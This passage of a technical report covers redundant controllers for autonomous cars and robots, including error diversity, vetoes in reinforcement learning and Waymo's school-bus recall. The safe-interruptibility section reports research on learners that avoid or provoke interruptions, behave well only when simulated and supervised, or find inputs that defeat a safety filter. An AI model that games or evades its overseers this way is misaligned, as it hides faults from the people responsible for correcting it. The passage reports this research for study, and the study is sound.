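Nagao and Machida conclude that detectors with different architectures tend to cover each other's errors better, and most of their pairs fit this. However, pairing YOLOv8n with SSD did hardly better than pairing two YOLO models. Because different architectures do not guarantee different errors, engineers have to measure how much the errors overlap for each pair.

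A vote can also waste the diversity that exists. On a standard detection score from 0 to 1, a majority vote among four detectors scored 0.609, above the best single detector's 0.588, but a vote among five scored only 0.559.

### Restoring damaged copies before a second one fails

Some joint failures build up over time. A flipped bit or an attack damages one network, nobody notices, and later a second network goes wrong too. *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems* (Wen, Mendonça et al., 2025) proposes regularly reloading the networks from a safe copy, one at a time, whether or not they seem damaged.

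In one experiment, three different networks trained on a large set of German traffic signs recognised them with 92 to 96 per cent accuracy. The overlap in errors for each pair was the number of images both got wrong divided by the number the weaker one got wrong. This overlap averaged 0.37, whereas independent errors would give about 0.05. Damaging each network by changing one of its internal numbers cut its accuracy to between 75 and 77 per cent.

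A mathematical model of a system in use takes these measurements as inputs. It assumes that a healthy network becomes damaged after about 25 minutes on average, that a damaged one stops working after another 25 minutes, and that the system reloads one network every 5 minutes. Each reload takes half a second. The table gives the modelled chance that the system's output is not wrong.

| Networks | Reloaded only after they stop working | Also reloaded every 5 minutes |
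|---|---|---|
| One | 0.848 | 0.920 |
| Two | 0.944 | 0.967 |
| Three | 0.903 | 0.953 |

Two networks do better than three because the pair gives no output when its members disagree, and the model does not count a missing output as an error. A pair suits a car that can wait for the next image or use a fallback, but not one that needs an output immediately.

The figures for three networks are probably too high. The formula behind them seems to have a misplaced bracket, because it gives three damaged networks a higher score (0.927) than two healthy ones and a damaged one (0.882). With the standard formula the paper quotes, three healthy networks would score 0.947 instead of 0.989. The damage rates are also assumptions, and the voter in the model never fails.

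Reloading the networks from a safe copy should still help against any damage that accumulates, since it shortens the time in which a second network can fail. It does not remove errors from training, because the safe copy contains them too. In the model, without regular reloading, raising the overlap from 0.1 to 1 cut the reliability of two networks by about 13 per cent and of three by about 26 per cent.

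The same group had earlier tested redundant detectors in a simulated car. In *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems* (2024), Wen, Mendonça and colleagues found that a majority vote among three detectors could tolerate one damaged detector and could delay collisions when at least one was healthy. All three received the same camera images, so a dirty lens would have affected them all.

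### What each kind of diversity leaves shared

Engineers can make controllers differ in several ways, and each leaves some causes of failure in common.

| What engineers vary | Failures this can separate | What the controllers may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Glare in a camera, a weak radar echo | Heavy snow, mud, a knock to the bumper, the power supply |
| Training data | Gaps and labelling mistakes in one data set | Events too rare for any data set, the same labelling rules |
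| Architecture | Weaknesses of one type of network | Sensors and training data |
| Training objective | Dangers that one objective undervalues | Dangers that both objectives leave out |
| Team | One group's slips and habits | The specification, textbooks and tools |
| Hardware | A defect or overheating in one chip | The program's own mistakes, the power supply |

Giving the controllers different sensors looks like the most promising choice, because a controller cannot recover information that its sensor never recorded. When Gottschalk and colleagues showed five networks the same three-dimensional digits, each from a different angle, the correlation between errors fell to about 0.24. Each network was right 70 to 82 per cent of the time, yet all five were wrong on only 3 per cent of digits. If their errors had been independent, all five would have been wrong on about 0.1 per cent.

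A second sensor of the same kind may add little. When Nagao and Machida moved a simulated camera 30 centimetres to the side, the detector still got 15.5 per cent of objects wrong in both views. When they kept the camera and replaced the detector instead, the two detectors got the same 9.6 per cent of objects wrong. Cameras and lidar differ far more than two cameras do, and Fu and colleagues observed complementary errors in real driving systems, which suggests that such differences can be useful.

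In Gottschalk and colleagues' tests, separate training data reduced the correlation but a new architecture did not. Nagao and Machida, however, got clear gains from some changes of detector. The results probably differ because Gottschalk and colleagues' second architecture only added one layer to the first, while Nagao and Machida compared detectors that work in quite different ways.

Engineers can also build diversity into the training objective. Gottschalk and colleagues penalised each network for giving a high probability to its partner's wrong answers. A mild penalty lowered the correlation to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one point from 93.5 per cent. A very strong penalty pushed the correlation below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from over 91 per cent to about 72. Low correlation doesn't help if it comes from new mistakes, so engineers should check how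 often both networks are wrong.

**Separate teams** still work from one specification, and how much it has to prescribe depends partly on how the machine compares its controllers. Knight and Leveson's students received a short statement of what the program should do. In one of the UCLA experiments, the specification was 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms and intermediate results so that the programs could compare them, which made the programs more alike. An acceptance test needs only a plan and a world model in a common format, so it leaves the teams freer to differ.

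The checker's definition of danger is the hardest thing to diversify. According to Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020), the company's camera channel and its radar and lidar channel build separate world models but both apply the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. If such rules ignored the chance that a child might run out from behind a parked bus, both channels would approve driving past the bus at full speed, even if they detected it perfectly.

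Giving each channel its own rules would bring back the disagreements about acceptable risk and cause more false vetoes. Engineers can instead keep one set of rules and test it separately, for example by applying it to recorded crashes using the true positions of everyone involved. This would reveal dangers that the rules would miss even if the controllers perceived the road perfectly.

Diversity can also fade after the car leaves the factory, if an update trains every controller on the same new data.

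### Can engineers test the controllers separately?

Mobileye runs one fleet of test cars with only cameras and another with only radar and lidar. It says that validating the two systems separately can take tens of thousands of hours of data instead of millions. The idea is to measure two modest failure rates and multiply them.

The saving follows from the rule of three. If a system fails with probability p in each hour, the chance that it gets through n hours without failing is

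(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If the chance of a failure in each hour is a constant p, the chance of seeing no failures in n hours is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5 per cent when pn is about 3. After n hours without a failure, engineers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that p is below 3/n.

Steiner set a target for driverless cars of one failure in 100 million hours. Testing the whole system directly would take 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34 years for 1,000 cars driving nonstop. If two controllers fail independently, each can fail as often as once in 10,000 hours, because 1/10,000 × 1/10,000 is 1 in 100 million. Testing for that rate takes 30,000 hours per controller, or 60,000 in all. Being 95 per cent confident about both results at once raises the total to about 74,000 hours.

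Dependence removes most of this saving. Gottschalk and colleagues show that if two controllers have the same small failure rate p, and the correlation between their failures is ρ, then

chance that both fail ≈ ρ × p + p²

With ρ at 0.01 and p at 1 in 10,000, the first term is 1 in a million, which is already 100 times the target. To meet the target, each controller has to be much better, and proving that takes longer.

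| Correlation | Failure rate each controller may have | Test hours for each | Total test hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 6 million |
| 0.05 | 1 in 5 million | 15 million | 30 million |
| 0.5 | 1 in 50 million | 150 million | 300 million |

At a correlation of 0.5, testing the controllers separately takes as long as testing the whole system, and most pairs of networks in Gottschalk and colleagues' first experiment had a higher correlation than that.

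Gottschalk and colleagues also estimated how many labelled images it would take to test car perception, using German road deaths and assuming a tenfold improvement on human drivers. In their most favourable case, direct testing takes 1.5 trillion images. Testing two independent systems would take 52 million, but a correlation of 0.01 between them raises the number to 36.9 billion.

Proving that the correlation is low enough to ignore would take nearly as many hours as the direct test. In the example, the correlation would have to be no larger than the failure rate of each controller, 1 in 10,000. Confirming that it is below this limit would take about 270 million hours, even if the true correlation were zero. The two fleets could not supply this evidence. A car with only cameras and a car with only lidar do not meet the same pedestrian at the same moment, so their records do not show whether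 both would have missed her.

This evidence does not show that Mobileye's two channels have strongly correlated errors. Gottschalk and colleagues used small images and point out that their results do not apply directly to sensors as different as cameras, radar and lidar. Testing each channel in a separate fleet is also a good way to find and fix its own mistakes. But multiplying the two failure rates assumes that the failures are independent, which separate tests cannot establish.

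A better test is to run both controllers in the same car and count how often both are wrong at once. Engineers can speed this up by concentrating on hard scenes. In the earlier example, where 1 per cent of scenes were hard, both controllers fail once in 10,000 scenes overall but once in 100 hard ones. To turn the result into an overall failure rate, engineers need to know how common hard scenes are on the road. They can also collect only the kinds of hard scene they have thought of.

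### The Byzantine proposal

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose to protect AI systems with a method from distributed computing. A Byzantine fault is one in which a part may do anything at all. As with agreement on sensor readings, tolerating f such parts takes 3f + 1 in total, and at least 2f + 1 must agree before the system acts. With four AI modules, for example, three have to approve an action, and one malicious module cannot force a dangerous one through.

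Under this method, a single broken or malicious module cannot stop the machine by objecting to everything, as it could if any one controller had a veto. deVadoss and Artzt also want the modules to differ in design, training data, hardware and supplier, which would reduce shared faults.

One of their own examples shows the main difficulty, which is that majority voting can fail when most modules make the same mistake. Four of a car's five modules classify an object on the road as a plastic bag and vote to drive on, while the fifth classifies it as a person and votes to brake. The car drives on, which is right because the object is a bag. If it were a person and the four modules had still classified it as a bag, the votes would be identical and the car would hit them. Majority voting had the same problem in the earlier scene where only controller C had detected the pedestrian.

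The guarantee also depends on a limit to the number of faulty modules. Four modules can tolerate one fault, but a gap in the training data that affects all of them counts as four faults. deVadoss and Artzt acknowledge that modules with a shared flaw could "consistently agree on a bad decision". They report no experiments, so they have not measured how often their varied modules would fail together. The design needs four times the computing power to tolerate one fault, plus several rounds of messages for each decision.

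Good modules may also fail to agree. If two vote to pass an obstacle on the left and two on the right, no action gets three votes. deVadoss and Artzt suggest that one module could act as leader and propose an action for the others to validate. This is close to an acceptance test, but a dangerous plan can still go ahead when only one module rejects it.

Byzantine agreement is better suited to facts that every healthy controller should agree on, such as which sensor readings arrived, which plan a controller submitted and which controller is in charge. It is less suited to judging whether a plan is safe, because one well-founded objection may deserve more weight than three approvals.

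## How a controller learns from a peer's actions and from vetoes

Only one controller drives the car at a time, but all of them can learn from what happens. A reserve controller can observe how a peer passes an obstacle, and a controller whose proposal has just been vetoed can observe how the fallback stops the car. In both cases the car did something the learner had not proposed, so the learner must not attribute the result to its own proposal.

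### Whose action earned the reward

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. After each action the controller receives a reward, a number that engineers make high for progress and low for danger. Many methods keep a value Q(s, a), which estimates the total reward that will follow if the machine takes action a in state s. Q-learning, a standard method, updates this value after every step:

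new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × highest Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, α sets how quickly the value changes, and γ sets the weight given to later rewards. The last term uses the best action available in the next state.

Suppose a learner approaches the obstacle in the middle of its lane. It gives a value of 6 to passing at 1.2 metres, which would hit the obstacle, and 4 to passing at 2 metres. It proposes 1.2 metres, a peer vetoes this, and the car carries out the peer's proposal of 2 metres. The car earns a reward of 1 and reaches a state whose best action has a value of 10. With α at 0.5 and γ at 0.9, the bracket is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.

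| What the learner records | Value of 1.2 m | Value of 2 m | Next proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 6 | 4 | 1.2 m |
| The action the car took, 2 m (correct) | 6 | 7 | 2 m |
| Its own proposal, 1.2 m (incorrect) | 8 | 4 | 1.2 m |

With the incorrect record, the controller attributes the peer's success to the dangerous action. If the peer keeps intervening, the value of 1.2 metres rises towards 10, and the car hits the obstacle the first time the peer fails to intervene.

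The incorrect record still measures what happens when the learner proposes 1.2 metres in a machine that will correct it. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, explain that engineers can decide whether a controller learns to account for the veto. If it records its proposals, it learns how to act with the veto in place and comes to rely on it. If it uses Q-learning and records the actions the machine took, it learns as if there were no veto.

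Even with the correct record, the value of 1.2 metres stays at 6 because the car never tried it. If that value had started at 12, the learner would keep proposing 1.2 metres indefinitely, since the value of 2 metres never rises above 10.

Q-learning can use a peer's actions because it is off-policy, so it can learn the value of one way of driving while the car drives in another. An on-policy method learns the value of the behaviour the car is following. Sarsa, the best-known example, replaces "highest Q(s′, a′)" in the formula with the value of the action the car takes next. Suppose a second veto follows in the next state and a fallback worth 2 replaces the action worth 10. Sarsa's bracket is then 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, and the value of passing at 2 metres falls from 4 to 3.4 instead of rising to 7. The lower value is accurate if the fallback will always intervene there, but if the second veto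 was false, the checker's mistake has reduced the value of a good manoeuvre.

Off-policy learning can also go wrong when a peer steers into a narrow gap that it can handle but the learner cannot. The learner then updates from its own estimate for a state it has never driven in, and that estimate may be far too high.

Facts about the car and the road do not depend on which controller was driving. If the car took 33 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, every controller can use that measurement to improve its world model.

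### What to record after a veto

Engineers can train on a veto in three main ways.

| Method | What the controller learns | What it does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Record the replacement action and its result | How the fallback or peer gets out of trouble | That its own proposal was dangerous |
| Penalise the blocked proposal | To stop proposing what the checker blocks | Whether the checker was right |
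| Remove unsafe actions before the choice | To choose well among the permitted actions | Anything about the removed ones |

A single veto can produce two records, one for the replacement action with its real result and one for the vetoed proposal with a penalty. In the example, a penalty of −10 with no next state would lower the controller's value for 1.2 metres from 6 to −2 without the car having to hit anything.

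*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared three ways of handling unsafe actions: replacing the action with a safe one, moving it to the nearest safe one, and letting the controller choose only from safe ones. All three kept the machine safe on two balancing tasks, an upright pendulum and a four-rotor drone. Replacement worked best on average over five learning algorithms, and penalizing the controller each time the safety check intervened improved training further.

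Their safety check may reject a safe action but never approves a dangerous one, provided its model covers everything relevant to safety. A peer in traffic makes both kinds of mistake, and a learner penalized for every veto is also penalized for the false ones. In the earlier example with three checkers, any one of which could veto, a false veto came every 6 minutes and a dangerous proposal every 100 hours. That is about 1,000 false vetoes for each real danger, so a controller that received the same penalty for every veto would learn mostly from the checkers' mistakes. Engineers can reduce this problem by waiting for evidence before applying the penalty. If the pedestrian who triggered the veto turns out a second later to be a shadow, the blocked proposal should not be penalized.

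Filtering out unsafe actions in advance avoids wasted proposals but makes the controller rely most on the checker. A controller that chooses only from offsets between 1.5 and 3 metres learns nothing about an offset of 1.2 metres. Training never corrects its value for that offset, so if the filter fails, 1.2 may score highest. A good record with the filter on is therefore weak evidence that the controller would be safe without it. Engineers can measure this reliance by running the controller in a simulator with the filter off, or by logging what it would have proposed without the filter.

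### A student with a verified teacher

In *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2024) built a version of Simplex whose high-performance controller (the student) trains in a simulator and then keeps learning on a real robot. Its safe controller (the teacher) is based on a physics model and has a mathematical proof of safety.

A coordinator switches between the student and the teacher using a safety index of the same form as Nesti and colleagues' instability index for the pendulum. The safety index reaches 1 at the edge of the safety envelope, the region the robot must not leave. The teacher takes over when the index reaches a threshold below 1 (0.65 on the team's four-legged robot) and keeps control for a fixed number of steps (10 on that robot) before the student resumes.

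The proof determines the length of this period. The teacher steers towards a point nearer the centre of the envelope, and each step reduces a measure of the remaining distance to at most β times its previous value. If β is 0.8 and the measure has to fall from 0.5 to 0.05, the teacher needs 11 steps, because 0.8¹¹ is the first power of 0.8 below one tenth. A longer period gives the student more examples of safe driving to learn from and more room to experiment afterwards.

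Those examples go into the replay buffer, a store of past steps from which the student trains on random samples. The student's command is the sum of a fixed part, which comes from a physics model, and a learned part. Only the learned part changes in training, so the record has to state what the learned part should have been:

corrected learned part = teacher's command − fixed part

Suppose the fixed part is 4 and the learned part is 3, so the student commands 7. The teacher commands 1 instead, and the robot carries out the teacher's command. To credit the reward to that command, the buffer stores −3 for the learned part, because 4 + (−3) = 1, along with the reward and next state that followed.

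Cao and colleagues first tested the system on a simulated cart balancing a pole. The student had trained with randomly varied friction and disturbances, and the test used friction outside the training range. After two further training episodes of at most 1,500 steps each, the system with a teacher stayed inside the safety envelope from three starting points. A student with no further training left the envelope, as did one that kept learning without a teacher. Training was also faster and steadier with the teacher.

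The student controller was trained in simulation to walk at 0.6 metres per second, then tested on the real robot with a target speed of 0.35 metres per second. The robot had to keep its height, heading and speed within set limits. The simulator-trained student broke those limits, as did a version that continued to learn for 20 episodes of 15 seconds without a teacher. With the teacher, the robot stayed within the limits from the first episode.

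Cao and colleagues then switched the teacher off in the twentieth episode, after about 300 seconds of learning, and the student walked safely. This is the right way to test whether the student relies on the teacher's veto, but one 15-second run cannot reveal rare failures.

### Newer versions and a harder test

In *Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments* (2025), the teacher's recoveries also go into the student's replay buffer, which the student samples uniformly. Recoveries are rare compared with ordinary walking, so uniform sampling may seldom pick them.

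*Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) keeps the teacher's experience and the student's in separate buffers. The closer the robot is to the edge of safety, the more the student trains on the teacher's records. In the simplest setting, the teacher's share of each training batch equals the safety index. At an index of 0.3, a batch of 100 steps contains 30 from the teacher and 70 from the student. At the edge of safety, the index is 1 and all 100 steps come from the teacher.

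On a simulated cart and pole, learning from the teacher's records made training faster and more stable and raised rewards. A student trained on a single mixed buffer was less safe in rarely visited situations. The teacher seldom had to intervene after episode 50.

The student can also outperform its teacher. Mao and colleagues ran a simulated four-legged robot over uneven ground with unexpected ice. The teacher alone completed the course in 55.5 seconds. The combined system took 45.3 seconds and used 19 per cent less energy, because the student also learned from controlling the robot itself.

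*Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments* (Cai, Mao and Lebiere, 2026) describes a newer system called CogRun. It keeps the two buffers but adds a reward of −1, weighted by half, whenever the fallback takes over. It also selects past experiences that are recent, frequent or similar to the present situation. Near the limit of safe operation, it mixes the learner's command with an average of the fallback's commands from those experiences.

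In a real forest, the robot made 20 trips with each system while it learned to turn camera images into movement.

| System | Lost balance | Collided | Entered terrain beyond its abilities | Completed the trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogRun | 0 | 0 | 1 | 19 |
| Real-DRL | 7 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Model predictive shielding | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |

Real-DRL fell or collided on nine of 20 trips in this forest, although Mao and colleagues describe its safety as assured. The safety proof assumes that the difference between the physics model and the real ground stays within a bound, and loose stones may push it past that bound.

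Cai and colleagues tested the parts of CogRun separately only in a simulated vehicle, so CogRun's better result does not show which change helped most in the forest. In the simulation, selecting relevant experiences raised the reward, and mixing in the fallback's commands raised it further. If the fallback once passed a tree on the left and once on the right, the mixing could fail as averaging two offsets does in the lane example. A separate check, which brings in the fallback when the robot is less than 1.2 metres from an obstacle, would then have to catch the mistake.

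### Avoiding and provoking interruptions

A learner that learns from vetoes may change its behaviour in ways nobody intended. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, gives the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person switches the robot off and brings it inside, so it earns nothing. Carrying boxes then earns 0.5 on average, ignoring walking time, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though its owner only wanted to protect it from the rain.

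The opposite can happen if an interruption leads to a high reward. Suppose a learner gets an average reward of 2 from a difficult merge, while a dangerous proposal makes a skilled peer take over and get a reward of 5. If the learner credits the peer's reward to its own proposal, it will learn to propose the dangerous action so that the peer drives.

Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if it learns the behaviour that would be best without interruptions, even when it is interrupted during training. *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), a summary from MIRI, the research institute where Armstrong was an associate, describes the aim as an agent that acts as though nobody will interrupt it again. Such a learner has no reason to prevent or cause interruptions.

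They prove that Q-learning has this property under several conditions:

- The world has a finite number of states and actions, and every state can eventually lead to every other.
- Rewards are bounded, and the learning rate α shrinks at a suitable pace.
- The learner's own choices become steadily less random.
- The machine continues to try every action in every state, however long it runs.

Ordinary Sarsa fails because it learns from the fallback's next action. A small change fixes this by using the action the learner itself would have chosen next. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly for a good overall behaviour could be safely interruptible.

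The last condition is a serious problem for safety vetoes because the machine must sometimes carry out an action despite the interruption. Under one of the schedules in the proof, it ignores an interruption with probability c ÷ log t, where t is the number of steps so far. Even after a million steps, a machine with c at its maximum of 1 would ignore about 7 per cent of interruptions. A smaller c lowers the figure, but it can never be zero. That is acceptable in a simulator, where a crash does no harm. The theorem does not apply to a car that enforces every veto, and a blocked action there can keep a value that is too high, like the 12 in the earlier example.

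Langlois and Everitt tested how different methods respond to an overseer. Their agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real, and a mistake in the reward lets it earn an extra point by exploiting a loophole. Before the real task, a supervisor simulates the agent and aborts the task if the simulated agent exploits the loophole. The agent earns 0 points for completing the task in simulation and 2 for completing it for real, and loses 3 points if the supervisor aborts it. One time in ten, the agent gets the setting it didn't choose. The averages below follow from these rewards.

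| Method | Setting it chooses | Exploits in simulation? | Tries to exploit for real? | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and repaired Sarsa | Real | Yes | Yes | −2.6 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulation | Yes | Yes | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | No | Yes | 2.7 |
| An honest agent, for comparison | Real | No | No | 1.8 |

Each method produced the same behaviour in all 100 training runs. Evolution strategies, which try out many variants of a controller and keep what scores well, learned to behave well only when simulated. Ordinary Sarsa went where nobody was checking, but did not disguise its behaviour. The repaired Sarsa ignores the supervisor even though it is on-policy, so how a method responds to interruptions depends on whether its value estimates include them, not on whether it is on-policy.

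Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning may be preferable here despite its low reward, because it makes the loophole obvious to the overseer. Likewise, in a car, a controller that keeps proposing dangerous actions leaves evidence of its faults in the veto log, while one that has learned to get past the checker leaves none. Langlois and Everitt cite earlier work by Saunders and colleagues in which a learner found inputs that defeated a learned filter. Penalising vetoes increases the incentive to get past the checker, so engineers should test the checker against the trained controller as well as the original one.

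Ignoring interruptions also has a drawback. In another of the tests, an agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its actions would then be random. The Q-learning agent drank it, because it treated the random actions as external to the task. A controller that learns this way might fail to avoid manoeuvres that damage its own steering.

### Interruptions among several learners

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) shows that the problem returns when several learners affect one another. In its example, Adam's self-driving car is ahead of Bob's on a narrow road. Adam often takes over to brake, which slows both cars, but he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, and Adam is afraid to brake even when it snows and he needs to slow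 down.

El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that interruptions do not distort what a learner learns from a given step if each learner records every learner's actions and uses an update rule that does not itself depend on the interruptions. Learners that record only their own actions can fail even in a simple game. Suppose two players each choose 0 or 1 and earn a point if they match. The second player prefers 1 and explores at random a tenth of the time, so when the first player chooses 0, they match 5 per cent of the time. If interruptions force the second player to choose 1 nine times in ten, that falls to 0.5 per cent, and the first player's records do not show why.

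The remedy is to signal every learner when an interruption has affected any of them, so that they can leave out those steps when learning. This is easy inside one car, because the arbiter can send every controller the action it carried out, along with any veto. Other cars on the road are unlikely to provide such a signal.

Leaving out vetoed steps can also mislead the learner. The proof requires that, once the state and action are known, an interruption gives no further information about what would happen next. A peer with different sensors breaks this condition, because it vetoes an action when it has detected something the learner has missed. Suppose one overtake in ten is dangerous because of an oncoming car that only the peer's radar can detect, and the peer vetoes every one of those overtakes. If the learner leaves out the vetoed cases, every overtake in its records succeeds, and it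 concludes that overtaking there is safe. It should instead keep the vetoed cases and add the radar's detections to them.

### When disagreement teaches and when it causes copying

Disagreement between peers is most useful for finding scenes to learn from. If one controller detects a pedestrian and another does not, later camera images may show which was right. Engineers can then label the earlier images with the pedestrian's actual position, rather than the peer's output, and train the mistaken controller on them.

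Disagreement about actions needs more care, because both proposals may be safe. Suppose engineers train a controller to match its peers, one of which passes an obstacle at −2 metres and the other at +2. A common training method minimises the squared difference from each example:

(u + 2)² + (u − 2)²

This is smallest at u = 0, so the controller learns to drive into the obstacle. A method that can represent both choices avoids this error, but there is still no reason to train away a difference between two safe actions.

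Matching also reduces the value of having several controllers. In the earlier example, two controllers each failed on one demand in 1,000 and shared 5 per cent of their failures, so both failed on about 51 demands in a million. Suppose training on each other's actions halves each controller's failure rate but raises the shared part to 50 per cent. Both now fail on 0.5 × 0.0005 of demands, or 250 in a million, which is about five times as often as before.

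Assigning credit carefully does not remove this risk. Q-learning converges to the same values whoever chose the actions, provided the conditions of its convergence proof hold, so two controllers with the same states, actions and rewards will eventually learn the same value for each action. Real networks with different sensors may not become identical, but shared experience makes them more alike. If only one controller teaches the other, as in the work of Cao and colleagues, the teacher stays unchanged, but the student can inherit its mistakes. When both learn from each other, engineers can keep some of each one's training data separate and, after every round of training, count how often both are wrong on the same hard scenes.

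## How a lesson spreads across a fleet

A car that learns only from its own driving will not learn about most rare dangers, because it will never meet them. Suppose a danger arises once in a million hours of driving. A car that drives 500 hours a year would meet it about once in 2,000 years. A fleet of 10,000 cars drives 5 million hours a year, so the fleet would meet it about five times a year. If the experience of the cars that meet it reaches the others, they can prepare for a danger that almost none of them will ever meet.

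Mistakes spread the same way. An update that adds one failure per 100,000 hours would cause one failure every 200 years in a single car, but about 50 a year across the fleet.

Driverless taxis build up driving hours faster than private cars. When NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation into the taxi company Waymo in October 2025, Waymo's cars were covering about 2 million miles a week. At an average of 20 miles per hour, that is 100,000 hours a week, enough to meet a once-in-a-million-hours situation every ten weeks. NHTSA's investigators knew of one Waymo car that had passed a stopped school bus, and they judged from the fleet's mileage that there had probably been similar incidents.

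### One fault, from detection to repair

Drivers in Texas must stop and stay stopped for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them. Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form manufacturers file for a recall.

The cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. It had not caused this problem until the software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes decided that a car waiting for a bus was in the bus's way, and moved the car on. Testing the new predictions on their own might not have revealed the danger, because it came from how the older feature used them.

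Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then drove on before the arm had folded back. Engineers identified the pattern in October, while investigating a rise in cars passing buses. One odd event is hard to interpret, so a fleet operator has to count similar events and compare their rate before and after each release.

Once engineers know the cause, they can turn the recording into a test that the faulty version fails. Here, a simulated car would stop for a bus and pass only if it stayed put until the lights went off and the arm folded back. Engineers can vary the scene by adding a queue behind the car or a clear lane ahead of it. They should also repeat each variant, because the same driving model can behave differently from one run to the next.

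The repair can be a changed controller or a new veto rule. A rule against moving while a school bus's stop arm is out is quick to write and blocks the mistake whichever controller makes it. But it works only if the car detects the arm, and it needs exceptions, such as when a police officer waves the car on. Waymo changed its driving software so that staying stopped for a school bus takes priority over getting out of another vehicle's way.

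Regression tests then rerun situations that earlier versions handled well, to check that the repaired version still does. For this repair, they should include encounters with ambulances and fire engines, because a car that is now more likely to stay put might block one.

The new version then goes through a silent trial, running in ordinary cars without controlling them. Engineers compare its proposals with what the current version does, and the car's other controllers can test the proposals too. Such a trial could have exposed the August fault, since the new version would have proposed driving on while the old one kept the car waiting. But the trial cannot show the results of proposals that the car does not follow. If the new version proposes an overtake that the car does not make, for example, engineers cannot observe whether the car would have got back into its lane in time.

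Waymo decided on 30 October to release the repair outside its normal schedule. It sent out the new software in steps between 5 and 17 November, until all 3,067 affected cars had it. By then, eight weeks had passed since the first known case. At 2 million miles a week, the fleet had driven about 16 million miles in that time.

Rolling back to the previous version can be faster than writing a repair, but it undoes any other improvements in the newer release, and the old version may not work with newer maps or sensors. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the regulator NHTSA asked Waymo for much of the information that a rollback requires. For each relevant change, it asked which versions came before and after, which cars received the change, whether Waymo had withdrawn the old version, and whether the changed part was interchangeable with earlier ones.

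An operator can also restrict where or when its cars drive while engineers work on a repair. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of road that it could not safely cross. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that the company changed its weather restrictions and maps the same day and began a recall four days later. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, according to NHTSA. NHTSA also reports that after a separate problem with construction zones, Waymo restricted motorway driving while it developed new software.

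The Austin school district asked Waymo for a similar restriction, to keep its cars off the road at the start and end of the school day. Waymo said its repairs were sufficient and declined to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

### Did the violations stop?

Official records show that Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses after every car had received the repair. The earliest reports are ambiguous. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter dated 20 November, reports 19 violations since the start of the school year, including five after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the repair, because the release took until 17 November.

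That explanation does not cover the later cases. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. In early December, the district had lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test of two cars. Two or three more violations followed, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, and the district's count reached 24 by mid-January.

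The violation on 12 January had a different immediate cause from the fault in the recall. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by US accident investigators, the car stopped correctly and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five other vehicles passed the bus. Repairing the August fault could not have prevented the worker's mistake. A veto rule based on the stop arm might have kept the car from passing the bus, if the car had detected the arm and the worker could not override the rule.

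In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the repair was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete.

This does not show that the repair had no effect. The August release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the repair was complete, and almost a year passed between the repair and the new inquiry, so even a much lower rate of violations after the repair could produce most of the total. A fair comparison needs the number of violations and the number of stopped buses the cars met in each period. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential. Waymo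 says it has received no citations since March.

An Austin school official told The Texas Tribune (2026) that Waymo's cars "were not learning", whereas human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket. FOX 7 Austin reports that about 98 per cent of ticketed drivers did not get a second ticket that term. The comparison puts Waymo at a disadvantage, because its cars share a controller and together meet far more buses than one person does. But a shared controller should also let the company correct every car after the first ticket.

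### What a small trial can detect

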